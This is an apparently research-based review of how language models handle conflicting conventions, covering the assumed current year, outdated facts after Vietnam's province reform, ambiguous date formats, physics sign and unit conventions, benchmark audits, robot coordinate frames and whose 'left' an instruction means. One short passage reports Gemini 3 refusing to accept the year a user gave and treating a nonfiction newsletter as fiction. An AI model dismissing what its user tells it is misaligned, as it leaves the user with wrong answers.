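A language model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2050 there" with "will". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the year a model assumes is current by finding the point at which present and future verbs become more probable than past ones. In 13 base models, this point was on average about ten months from the end of the training data. Counts of years and verb tenses in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model family, gave similar years, so the default year again seems to follow the data.

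The researchers also asked the models directly for the current year, using ten wordings. In this test, confidence means the probability the model assigned to the year it gave.

| OLMo 2 model | Average year given | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, after pretraining | 2011 | 6.1% |
| 7B, after pretraining | 2016 | 5.7% |
| 1B, after fine-tuning as an assistant | 2023 | 60.0% |
| 7B, after fine-tuning as an assistant | 2023 | 52.5% |

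Fine-tuning made the models about ten times as confident, while model size made little difference. The most common year in the fine-tuning examples was 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in those examples by a set amount, such as 200, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly the same amount. When they removed every example that contained a year, the 1B model answered 2021 with only 19% confidence.

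This is direct evidence that a fairly small set of examples late in training can set a model's default, a possibility that Chen's experiments with numerals and words raised. It also shows how post-training can produce a confident error. The model outputs 2023 with the same confidence in every later year, because its weights contain no information about how much time has passed.

Giving the current year in the system prompt corrected the year that models stated but not their verb tenses. A 1B model fine-tuned on such prompts stated the correct year for 94.6% of the years tested, but its verb tenses switched at the right year for only 1.7% of them. Qwen3.5-27B did best on tense, at 53.3%, although it stated the right year every time.

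Models may also reject a date that a user gives them. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025 when the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it a day before its release in November 2025. dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had trained on data only through 2024 and accepted the date once it had internet access. The forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which the model's reasoning summary treated a nonfiction newsletter about 2025 as fiction. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem was.

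### Where to put the date

A model may give an outdated answer because it never learned the newer fact, or because it learned it but still favours the older one when the question has no date. To separate these cases, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. For each model, they kept only the changes for which it gave the newer holder a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. They then counted how often the model favoured the older holder when the question had no date but the newer holder when it had one.

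This happened for 4.1% of the remaining changes with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.1% with Qwen2.5-7B. The increase is consistent with larger models making more errors of this kind, but the smaller model could recall fewer of the newer facts, so the two percentages cover different sets of questions. Adding a date prefix recovered the newer holder in 61–81% of the conflicts across the four models. That range overstates how much dates help in general, because the researchers counted a conflict only if a date had already made the newer holder more probable.

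The best evidence on current models comes from Vietnam, which reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025, affecting thousands of places at once. Hòa Hiệp, a commune in the former province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, is now in Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province places like this were in. At least 20 models had learned of the reform, meaning that when the question mentioned the reform, they gave the new province at least half the time.

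When the question gave no date and didn't mention the reform, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. GPT-5.5 always named only the old province, even though separate checks showed it had access to the current date. When the question included "as of" followed by a month later than the reform, six models named only the new province in every answer.

Some of the old answers may be reasonable, because an address that includes an abolished district is a cue to use the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about places by their new names, without a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then named the new province first in 85–93% of answers, so their choice of map seems to depend on how the question describes the place. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, which the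 district cue can't explain.

The position of the date mattered a great deal. The table shows how often models gave only the old province when the question named a place and its old district but no province:

| Where the date appears | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi K3, lower for others |
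| An earlier message or a tool's output | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, told to call the tool |
| "As of ..." in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for the other | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for the other |

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt identifies the present, while a date in the question identifies the period the question is about. A model may use the system prompt date to answer "what day is it?" without using it to choose between two maps. The results of van Adrichem and colleagues fit this explanation, since their models could state the right year and still use the wrong tense.

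Without a date, the newest models do better than older ones, but not reliably. Nine of the 13 Claude models had learned of the reform, and seven of those named only the new province in at most 10% of answers. Opus 5.5 did so in 52% and Sonnet 5.5 in 51%. Turning on reasoning lowered Sonnet 5.5's figure to 9%, but it named both provinces, the old one first, in another 42% of answers.

The study didn't measure the models' probabilities, but it repeated some questions three times. Sonnet 5.5 gave the same kind of answer all three times on 56% of the undated questions, so resampling could reveal much of its uncertainty. The DeepSeek model was more consistent, at 80% or more, but it was set to choose the most probable word at each step, which can hide uncertainty.

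The default probably reflects the much larger amount of text from before the reform, but Phan and Nguyen didn't have the training data to check. They also tested models by giving them an old and a new document together. Seven small models that hadn't learned of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, and labelling each document with its date reduced this by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had learned of it gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time.

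#### Side effects of a date

Adding a date to a question can lead a model to change answers that should stay the same. When the question included "as of", Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 switched their answers for some places to a neighbouring province, even though the original province had kept its name.

The date in a model's prompt can affect its answers even to questions that have nothing to do with time. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) points out that software from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI inserts a date, almost always the current one, into many models' prompts. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that when only this date changed across 2024, accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by 2.5 percentage points on average between a model's best and worst dates. Calibration also varied. A typical change of date has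 a smaller effect than this gap between the year's extremes, and no date was consistently better than the others.

Prompting a model to treat an earlier date as the present also works only partly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to assume an earlier knowledge cutoff. The models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who the president is, but only 19.2% of the time on questions about the indirect effects of later events. With an assumed cutoff of 2018, for instance, a model should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. Reasoning helped with these indirect questions, and DeepSeek-R1 switched about 71% of the time.

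### Is 03/04/2026 in March or April?

Americans normally read 03/04/2026 as March 4 and Britons as 3 April. But 25/04/2026 can only be 25 April, because there is no month 25. Any date with a day above 12 is unambiguous for the same reason.

In a year of 365 days, 221 dates have a day above 12. Another 12, such as 04/04, mean the same thing in both formats. The remaining 132, or 36%, are conflict items. A model that always read ambiguous dates the American way would get every conflict item wrong but still get 64% of the year's British dates right.

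Other dates in the same document can show which format it uses. *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* describes a program that works this way. If a document contains 12/31/03, the program reads 01/02/03 there as 2 January. Without such a clue, it assumes that the day comes first.

Such clues should be common. If a document uses one format throughout and its dates fall randomly across the year, one other date has a 61% chance of revealing the format, and three have a 94% chance. Training text therefore reveals its date format far more often than captions reveal whose left is meant. A model could learn to use these clues, and would then need the majority format only when a date appears alone.

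One example in *Kanana* (2025), a report on a family of bilingual models, is consistent with this. A model had to convert four dates to a standard format. It read 01/02/2022 with the month first, like 12/31/2021 in the same list, and 02-01-22 with the day first, like 31-12-21, so both became 2 January 2022. The model warned that the dates with two-digit years were ambiguous, but didn't warn about 01/02/2022. We can't tell from one answer whether the model used the other dates as clues or had learned separate conventions for slashes and hyphens.

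Benchmark scores reveal little about whether models read ambiguous dates as day-first or month-first. *DateLogicQA* (2024) found that accuracy ranged from 57% for a format with the month's name to 31% for formats that number the days of the year. That gap probably reflects unfamiliar notation, since none of these formats requires a choice between day-first and month-first. *Date Fragments* (2025) includes ambiguous dates, but its grading rules accept every valid reading. One question asks for the date 60 days after 05/01/1225, which is March 6 if the day comes first and June 30 if the month does. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same grading rule. The rule is fair for testing arithmetic, but a model could choose the same format every time without losing a point.

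A test of the convention itself would use only the 132 conflict items. It would record the probability of each reading, first without a clue and then with a date such as 31/12/2025 added to the prompt, to see whether the model switches formats.

Even a clearly formatted date can be wrong for the user's time zone. Suppose a server in London inserts its own date into the prompt of a user in Los Angeles. In winter, London is eight hours ahead, so from 4 p.m. to midnight in Los Angeles, a model that takes "today" from the prompt would be one day ahead. The tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and by Zahran and colleagues wouldn't detect this error, because they used questions whose answers don't depend on the date.

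### Does "forward" mean Monday or Friday?

If someone says that Wednesday's meeting has moved forward two days, it could now be on Monday or Friday. English speakers can describe themselves as moving through time, as in "we're approaching the end of the year", so that forward means later and the meeting is on Friday. They can also describe events as moving toward them, as in "the deadline is barreling towards us", so that forward means earlier and the meeting is on Monday. Both quoted examples come from *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP* (2020).

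Psychologists have shown that a cue can change which answer people choose. In a 1998 study by McGlone and Harding, people read sentences that described time in one of these two ways, then read a sentence about a moved meeting. They tended to interpret "forward" in the way that matched the earlier sentences. Boroditsky found in 2000 that the cue doesn't have to mention time. People more often chose Friday after thinking about moving through space themselves, and Monday after thinking about objects moving toward them.

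"Next Wednesday" adds a second ambiguity. On Monday, June 1, 2026, it could mean June 3 or June 10. If a meeting set for next Wednesday moves forward two days, the new date could be June 1, 5, 8 or 12. Suppose 60% of speakers mean the later Wednesday, half of all speakers use "forward" to mean later, and the two choices are independent. June 8 and June 12 then each have a 30% chance, and June 1 and June 5 each have a 20% chance, so a calibrated model should give no date a probability above 30%.

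Tests of language models on the moved-meeting question are hard to find, in English or other languages. It is unclear whether models favour the more common reading, whether they respond to the same cues as people, or how confident they are. Researchers could easily adapt the human experiments by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to Monday and Friday after "we are approaching the deadline" and after "the deadline is approaching". They could then replace "moved forward two days" with "moved two days later", which has only one reading. A model that still answered Monday would have misread the question or made an arithmetic error, rather than chosen a different convention.

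Native speakers would need to write the questions for a version in another language, for the same reason as in the tests of GPT-4o in Hausa. Speakers of Aymara, a language of the Andes, commonly describe the past as in front of them and the future as behind, so a word-for-word translation of the English question might not sound natural to them.

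## Do conflicting signs, units and coordinates mislead models?

Conflicting scientific conventions do mislead models, but they probably cause only a small share of the strongest models' errors. In physics tests, many of the answers that graders marked wrong were right, and some questions left out a convention that the answer depended on. The clearest conflict in training data is in robotics, where large collections describe the same movement in different coordinate frames.

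A model may answer a question about left and right, or about dates, in a convention the user didn't mean. In a calculation, it can also start in one convention and finish in another, which makes the result wrong in both.

### Two correct conventions, one wrong result

Many physics textbooks write the first law of thermodynamics as ΔU = Q − W, where ΔU is the change in a gas's internal energy, Q is the heat it takes in and W is the work it does on its surroundings. Many chemistry textbooks write ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work the surroundings do on the gas. Suppose a gas takes in 100 joules of heat and does 40 joules of work by pushing a piston. The physics formula gives 100 − 40 = 60 joules. In the chemistry formula W is −40, so it also gives 100 + (−40) = 60 joules. But someone who puts the chemistry value of W, −40, into the physics formula gets the wrong answer, 100 − (−40) = 140 joules.

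Relativity combines a particle's energy and momentum into one quantity, p², whose size is the square of the particle's mass and whose sign depends on a convention called the metric signature. In units where the speed of light is 1, a particle with energy 5 and momentum 3 has a mass of 4. Under the signature (+, −, −, −), p² = 5² − 3² = 16, and the mass formula is m² = p². Under (−, +, +, +), p² = −5² + 3² = −16, and the formula is m² = −p². Combining p² from the second convention with the formula from the first gives a squared mass of −16, which no ordinary particle has.

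Switching metric signatures reverses the signs of some quantities but not others. *Aspects of astrophysical particle production and beyond the Standard Model phenomenology* (2019) lists which ones change. For instance, momentum written with a raised index keeps its sign, while momentum with a lowered index reverses it. The research literature uses both signatures. *Weyssenhoff fluid dynamics in general relativity using a 1+3 covariant approach* (2007) uses one and includes a conversion list for readers of authors such as Ellis and Hawking, who use the other.

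A Fourier transform turns a signal f(t) into its frequencies, and an inverse transform rebuilds the signal. One common pair is

F(ω) = ∫ f(t) e^(−iωt) dt and f(t) = (1/2π) ∫ F(ω) e^(iωt) dω.

Another pair puts a factor of 1/√(2π) in front of each integral. Either pair returns the original signal, but using the forward transform from the first pair with the inverse from the second multiplies the signal by √(2π), so a peak of height 1 comes back with a height of about 2.51.

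Image software usually measures y downward from the top of a picture, while graphs measure it upward from the bottom. Suppose a picture is 480 pixels high and contains a box 100 pixels tall, with its top edge 200 pixels down. The box's bottom edge is at 300 measured downward, or 180 measured upward. Someone who converts the top edge to the upward system gets 480 − 200 = 280. If they then add the height, as they would in the downward system, they put the bottom edge at 380, above the top of the box. The order of the coordinates can also cause errors. The pair (50, 200) means 50 across and 200 down in x-y order, but 50 down and 200 across in the row-column order that many programs use.

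Giving a term the wrong sign changes the sum by twice the term's size. The gas calculation is off by 80 joules and the box by 200 pixels. Some mixtures of conventions produce a visibly wrong result, such as the negative squared mass, but 140 joules looks as reasonable as 60.

Mixing conventions within a derivation could be common even in a model that matches the proportions in its training data. Suppose 80% of texts use one convention, and the model chooses afresh at each step in that proportion. Two steps would use the same convention 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and five steps only about 33% of the time. A model that treats its first step as a cue for the rest would avoid the problem. Hedging between conventions suits a single ambiguous caption, but a derivation has to use one convention throughout.

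### Signs with only one right value

A model can also lose a minus sign when there is no convention to choose, as in calculating the determinant of a matrix, a single number computed from a square grid of numbers. The usual method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid, then combines the results with alternating signs, starting with plus. An entry's position fixes its sign, a rule known as parity. No textbook uses the opposite pattern, so a wrong sign here is a bookkeeping error under any convention.

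In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) gave ten models 660 linear algebra problems to solve without tools. They traced each of the 1,156 wrong answers to its first mistake, which in 270 cases was a number of the right size with the wrong sign. Of these sign errors, 180 were in determinants, and 121 of those were parity errors.

The sign errors fall into three groups:

- **Parity errors.** The model loses track of the alternating pattern or leaves it out.
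- **Product errors.** The model multiplies signed numbers wrongly, as in (−3) × 5 = 15, or writes −(−4) as −4.
- **Isolated flips.** The model adds where it should subtract, or changes a sign without showing any working.

None of these sign errors involves a choice between two correct conventions. Stronger models also made far fewer of them. The four models that did worst on the largest determinants made 221 of the 270 errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro made none, although OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher overall, at 94.7% against 93.2%. Gemini also did the automatic classification of wrong answers, including its own 45, so its count of zero sign errors is a little less certain. All 45 were on eigenvalues, a harder task that builds on determinants.

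A follow-up paper, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026), traces one error by Qwen2.5-72B step by step. The model should have calculated 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83. It wrote a minus instead of a plus before a negative term, which turned −120 into +120, and then correctly evaluated the resulting expression to get 323.

The follow-up also found a bias toward minus signs. Across five open models, 1,037 errors had a minus where a plus belonged, and 491 had the reverse. In Qwen2.5-72B, two layers near the end of the network pushed toward a minus whatever the right sign was, and the same pattern appeared in the model before instruction tuning. The researchers suggest checking whether explicit minus signs outnumber plus signs in mathematical text, which could explain the bias. If so, frequencies in training data can also cause bookkeeping errors, and a consistent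 preference for one sign doesn't by itself show that two conventions conflict.

Models also make bookkeeping errors in physics problems. In an example from *Physics* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B correctly derived the energy of an electric dipole above a metal plane, then dropped a minus sign while simplifying and answered that the dipole settles at 90 degrees to the vertical instead of 0 or 180.

Giving a model tools helps to separate the two kinds of error. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 209 pairs of answers to theoretical physics problems, with and without software for algebra and literature searches. With tools, calculation errors, which include wrong signs and coefficients, fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors hardly changed. Algebra software can catch a lost minus sign, but it will process either version of the first law without flagging an error. The remedy for a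 convention error is to state the convention.

### Physics questions that leave out the convention

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 cases, the physicists attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that had rejected a right answer, and only 19 to the model.

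One faulty question had two right answers because it left out a convention. The task was to find the lowest energy of a grid of interacting quantum spins with an interaction strength of 1, but the question didn't specify which operators that number multiplied. Some physicists write such energies with Pauli matrices, σ, and others with spin operators, S = σ/2. Each interaction multiplies two operators, so using spin operators gives an energy ½ × ½ = ¼ as large. The auditors repaired the question by writing out the full energy formula.

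Another question, about a magnet in a magnetic field, had an answer that depended on whether the sum over neighbouring atoms counted each pair once or twice. Counting pairs twice doubles the interaction, which for a chain of atoms moves the phase transition from a field of 1 to a field of 2. The question also left out other information, including the number of dimensions, which is a fact about the system rather than a convention.

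The auditors also accepted answers in other valid conventions. One question asked about the force between the ends of a stretched polymer, and its reference answer was positive, giving the size of the attraction. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer had a minus sign, meaning that the force pulled inward, and the grader had given it no credit. The reviewer marked it correct because the question hadn't specified a sign convention.

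These are three of the nine faulty questions and grading mistakes that Ansari and colleagues present in detail. The other six include an arithmetic slip in a reference answer and a grader that treated two forms of the same fraction as different. They don't report how many of the 289 benchmark and grader errors involved conventions, and that number can't be estimated from examples chosen for illustration.

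#### How much did conventions affect the scores?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Most of the rise came from the auditors dropping 86 of the 202 questions as faulty instead of repairing them. The model averaged about 96 right answers before the audit (47.3% of 202) and about 91 after it (78.7% of 116).

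The reviewers examined only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Faulty questions that it had "passed" stayed in the test, which somewhat inflates its new score. Claude Fable 5's score rose almost as much, from 47.0% to 75.7%, even though its failures played no part in the selection, so the dropped questions were probably bad ones. But deciding whether the question or the model is at fault takes judgment. Two reviewers independently judged 84 of these questions and disagreed on 24, including 13 where one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement.

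The effect of repairs is clearer on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 32.3% on all 70 challenges. The auditors worked out their own reference answers for 56 of them, and against those answers the model scored 82.6% on the original wording. After they repaired 19 challenges and dropped two, it scored 87.5%, which is an increase from about 46 right answers to about 47. The repairs filled in missing conventions along with other gaps, so missing conventions probably lowered this model's score very little. Either it usually guessed the convention the auditors had in mind, or few of the repairs changed the answer.

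On CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about solids and other condensed matter, the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after repairs to 29 of the 50 questions. Some of the repairs corrected wrong reference answers, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of conventions either.

A few of the remaining model errors did involve signs from the wrong source. On one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol took an extra minus sign from a published paper in three of four attempts. The paper was correct but calculated a slightly different quantity.

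### When the textbook overrides the question

A model can also ignore a convention that the question states. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*. They wrote 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, and gave them to 39 models. Before the main test, they used Claude Sonnet 5's answers to look for ambiguities in the problems, and added any conventions they found missing.

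Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol got every problem right. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to sort the other models' errors into four types. In a "strong-prior" error, the model uses a familiar textbook result instead of what the question specified or what it had derived. This includes using the textbook's sign, metric or normalization instead of the stated one, but it also includes recalling formulas that don't apply, and the study doesn't separate the two.

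In one example, the question fixed the normalization of a conserved charge. Kimi K3 first derived the right answer,

Q/e + θeg/8π²,

and then multiplied it by e, the coupling constant, because textbooks usually scale electric charge that way. Its final answer was Q + θe²g/8π², which is correct in the textbook convention but not in the one the question had set. The geometry and algebra were fine. The error resembles a model's use of the ordinary value of pi after a prompt has redefined it.

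| Type of error | Share of errors, stronger half of models | Share of errors, weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Not following instructions | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Strong-prior errors occurred in about 1% of the stronger models' answers and about 4% of the weaker models', calculated by combining their share of errors with the published scores. The stronger models made far fewer errors altogether, but strong-prior errors declined more slowly than conceptual errors, so they make up a larger share of the stronger models' errors. That larger share doesn't show that better models hold more firmly to textbook conventions. The study didn't measure how confident the models were in these answers.

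Models can apply a familiar formula to a question it doesn't fit, even when no convention is involved. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, tested formulas from atmospheric science that hold only under certain conditions. For example, a straight-line formula for the warming effect of carbon dioxide works for small increases, but for a doubling it gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of the correct 3.71.

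Changing a sentence so that the usual formula no longer applied lowered accuracy by 13–57 percentage points in 16 open-model setups. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the usual formula's result. Errors that match a familiar result are therefore not enough to show that the training data contained two conventions, because one formula may simply appear far more often than its exceptions.

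Warning the models that the usual formula didn't hold recovered at most 8.4 points, while stating the right formula closed most of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash often answered that the formula was invalid but used it anyway. Leading models with reasoning turned on scored 97–99% on a related set of problems. If the same holds for conventions, naming the convention in the prompt should help weaker models more than warning them to be careful.

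### Units and bounding boxes

Unit errors seem to be rare, at least when a problem states its units. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) tested 18 models on 520 condensed matter problems. The best model got only about 29% right, but unit errors made up less than 2% of the mistakes. Writers usually print a unit next to its number, which gives a model a clear cue that it lacks when a caption says "left".

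The figure has some limits. GPT-4o sorted the errors, and a separate category for inconsistent notation also included misused units. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The scoring program could convert between units, so a right answer in an unexpected unit wouldn't necessarily have counted as an error.

A system of units is harder to recognize than a single unit. The force between two charges is q₁q₂/(4πε₀r²) in SI units and q₁q₂/r² in Gaussian units, which are common in older physics texts. Both formulas use the same letters for charge and distance, and the shorter one contains nothing to show that it belongs to another system. If a model confuses the two systems, the error might look like a forgotten factor or a wrong formula, so a count of "unit errors" could easily miss it.

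Datasets also differ in how they record the box around an object in an image. COCO records the left edge, top edge, width and height, while other datasets record two opposite corners. The numbers (100, 200, 300, 400) describe a box 200 pixels wide and 200 tall if they are corners, but one 300 wide and 400 tall if the last two are width and height. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, so their overlap, defined as the shared area divided by the combined area, is 40,000 / 120,000, or one third. Many tests require an overlap of at least one half, so a model could find an object perfectly and still fail because it wrote the box in the wrong format.

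Researchers can check for this by scoring the same answers in each format, as Chen and colleagues did with numerals and words. If accuracy rises sharply under one format, the model has found the objects but used a different convention.

### Robots trained in different frames

Robot datasets contain conflicting conventions that directly affect actions. Each record pairs what a camera saw with how the robot moved, often given as a change in the position of its gripper. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combines records from many types of robot and puts their actions into a common seven-number format, but it doesn't align the coordinate frames. The numbers are also positions in some datasets and speeds in others.

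Suppose two datasets each record a robot reaching forward 10 centimetres. The x-axis points forward in one dataset and to the right in the other, so the same movement is (10, 0) in the first and (0, 10) in the second. A model that minimizes squared error, with no sign of which frame applies, would predict the average, (5, 5). This is a diagonal movement of about 7 centimetres, which is wrong in both frames. If the two x-axes pointed in opposite directions, the average would be zero and the robot wouldn't move.

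The models trained on Open X-Embodiment choose among separate values instead of predicting an average, so they can in principle learn both movements. If every robot of one kind uses the same frame, the models may also be able to infer the frame from the robot's appearance in the picture. A new robot, or a familiar one in a laboratory that uses different axes, would remove that cue.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, warns that these inconsistencies can give a model conflicting examples and affect how much it benefits from more data. It recommends that datasets record their coordinate conventions and camera calibration along with the movements.

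#### Aligning the frames

The usual solution is to describe every movement relative to the camera, so that the numbers match the images the model receives. This requires knowing where the camera was relative to the robot, which many older datasets didn't record. *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024) therefore used a rougher method, swapping each dataset's axes until they pointed in similar directions across datasets.

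Later projects estimate the missing camera position. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) introduced software that does this for existing datasets and then converts their actions to the camera's frame. Models pretrained on the converted actions outperformed the baselines in simulation and on real robots. *H-VLA*, a model from September 2026, also uses a single camera frame for all its training examples. Its developers used recorded camera positions where they could and estimated the others. For one dataset, they made a separate estimate for each task because the camera might have moved.

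These results are good evidence that camera-based actions help, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from removing conflicts. A camera frame also makes the task easier, because a movement toward the right of the picture always has the same sign. A fairer test would convert the same data to one consistent frame that doesn't match the camera, such as one based at each robot's base with its axes aligned, and compare the results with those from the mixed data and the camera-frame data.

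Smaller conflicts can remain even with a shared camera frame. *Open-HumanWAM* (November 2026), a project that combines recordings of human hands and robots, points out that each wrist still has its own local axes. Two datasets could give the same position for a hand but different orientations. A 90-degree turn about the x-axis might twist the forearm in one dataset and bend the wrist in the other.

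Researchers could label the frame instead of converting the data. A robot model might learn from a short description of its axes, as the language model did from a stated convention in the experiment with numerals and words. A new robot's owner could also use the label to see which numbers to expect. But the label has to be part of the model's input. If it is only in the dataset's documentation, researchers can use it to convert the data, but the model still has to infer the frame without it.

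## What should a model do when an instruction does not say whose perspective it means?

A model should usually act on the most likely reading when the consequences of a mistake would be minor, and ask when they would be serious. In intermediate cases, it can act while saying which reading it is using. This advice comes from comparing consequences, not from tests on requests with an unstated frame. Researchers have measured how people choose a frame and how rarely some models ask questions, but mostly when it was unclear which object the user meant.

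### One request, several lefts

Suppose a user and a robot face each other across a desk with a cup between them, and the user says "move the cup to the left". The possible frames call for different actions:

| Whose left | Where the cup should go |
|---|---|
| The user's | toward the user's left hand |
| The robot's | toward the robot's left hand, the opposite way |
| The desk's own | to the left of whoever normally sits at the desk |
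| A separate camera's | toward the left edge of its picture, which could be on either side |

Most VLMs interpret "left" as the camera's left by default. This is the robot's left if the camera is on the robot's head, but the user's left if the camera hangs behind the user. The robot's choice can therefore depend on where the camera is.

Developers sometimes specify a frame in the robot's prompt, but they choose different ones. The prompt in *MotorMind* (2026) says that "left" in an instruction means the left of an external camera's picture, unless the instruction specifies otherwise. The model's movement outputs use a different frame, based on the robot, in which left is +Y. In *VoLo* (2026), the front camera reverses the robot's left and right. The prompt tells the model to reverse a user's directions before looking for the object in the picture, which assumes that the user means the robot's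 left. If a robot with this reversed camera were told to pick up the left of two cups, it would pick up a different cup under each prompt.

*VoLo* also tells the model to describe objects by their colour, type and surroundings, as in "the grey container next to the red block". This makes the model's own descriptions clear, but they don't show whose left the user meant.

A formal rule in the prompt might outweigh the user's words. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two contradictory descriptions of a mathematical function. When one was in formal notation and the other in plain language, about 87% of the answers that matched either description followed the formal one. The test asked for a single final answer, so it doesn't show whether the models would otherwise have pointed out the contradiction. It didn't involve robots, but a similar conflict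 could arise if a prompt defines left as +Y and a user says "my left".

#### What the robot can infer

The user's position is the most useful cue. If the user stands beside the robot and faces the same way, left is the same direction for both. A robot could sometimes avoid the ambiguity by moving to the user's side of the desk. The cup's position can help too, since a cup at the edge of the desk can only move one way.

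The robots in *Perspective alignment in spatial language* could see where their partner was and work out its view. They succeeded in about 90% of their exchanges without saying whose perspective they were using, because they checked what each description could mean from both perspectives. This helps when only one meaning fits the scene, but it doesn't settle which way to move a cup in the middle of an empty desk, where both directions are possible.

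Gaze can show which object someone means. In one of a handful of illustrative trials in *HEIR* (2026), a participant asked a robot to "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the table. Without gaze information the robot took the wrong object, while gaze identified the right one. *Gaze2Act* (2026) also uses gaze to choose objects and parts of objects, with a humanoid robot. A user's glance at an empty spot on the desk might likewise show where the cup should go, though identifying a location is a different test from identifying an object.

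Earlier conversation is a weaker cue. *Alignment and Priming of Spatial Perspective* (Andonova and Coventry) found that people's choice of perspective when describing routes depended on the one their partner had just used. But *Why do speakers mix perspectives?* (Tversky, Lee and Mainwaring, 1999) reported that about half of people's longer descriptions of places mix perspectives. If a user said "on your left" to a robot a minute ago, "left" is now more likely to mean the robot's left, but it could still mean the user's.

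### Which frame do people choose?

Speakers often use the listener's frame, even though their own takes less effort. *Viewpoint in the Visual-Spatial Modality*, by Pyers, Perniss and Emmorey, reports that speakers in a 1993 study by the psychologist Michael Schober used a perspective other than their own between 29% and 81% of the time, depending on the situation. It adds that they used the listener's view more when the two of them saw the scene from different sides. A summary of Schober (1995) in *Speakers, addressees, and frames of reference* suggests that the difficulty lies in leaving one's own viewpoint, however far away the other person's is.

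The speaker's goal also matters. Tversky and colleagues describe an experiment, adapted from Schober's, in which American and Japanese participants played secret agents. Each participant saw a sketch showing the positions of both agents and two identical objects, one of which might contain a bomb, and then wrote a short message.

| Purpose of the message | Used the partner's perspective |
|---|---|
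| Tell the partner which object matters | more than 90% |
| Ask the partner which object matters | more than 60% |
| Write a reminder for oneself | about 40% |

Tversky and colleagues prefer the explanation that people take on more of the work when their partner has more to figure out. Some messages probably used the partner only as a landmark, as in "the one near Z", so the percentages don't measure left and right alone. Still, telling a robot what to do resembles the situation in the first row of the table, which suggests that a user facing a robot will often mean the robot's left.

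That differs from what a model would learn from captions, where the viewer's frame seems to dominate. A caption's writer and reader see the picture from the same side, but a user facing a robot sees the scene from the opposite side to the robot, so a model could match its training captions perfectly and still have the wrong default for instructions.

#### When someone else is in the picture

People sometimes take another person's view even when they aren't talking to that person. Tversky and Hard (2009), in *Embodied and disembodied cognition*, showed 190 students a photograph of a book and a bottle on a table and asked, "In relation to the bottle, where is the book?" Some photographs also showed a man behind the table, looking at the book or reaching for it. In a second experiment, they showed 154 students the man reaching and asked either where the book was or where it was placed.

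| Photograph and question | Used their own view | Used the man's view |
|---|---|---|
| No man, where the book is | 72% | 3% |
| Man looking or reaching, where the book is | 54% | 25% |
| Man reaching, where the book is | 44% | 33% |
| Man reaching, where the book is placed | 22% | 50% |

The other students avoided the choice with phrases such as "next to". When the question was "where does he place the book?", only 8% used their own view. Talking about an action seems to make people more likely to take the viewpoint of whoever performs it. "Move the cup" is also about an action, which is another reason to consider the robot's left, although these students were describing a photograph, not giving an order.

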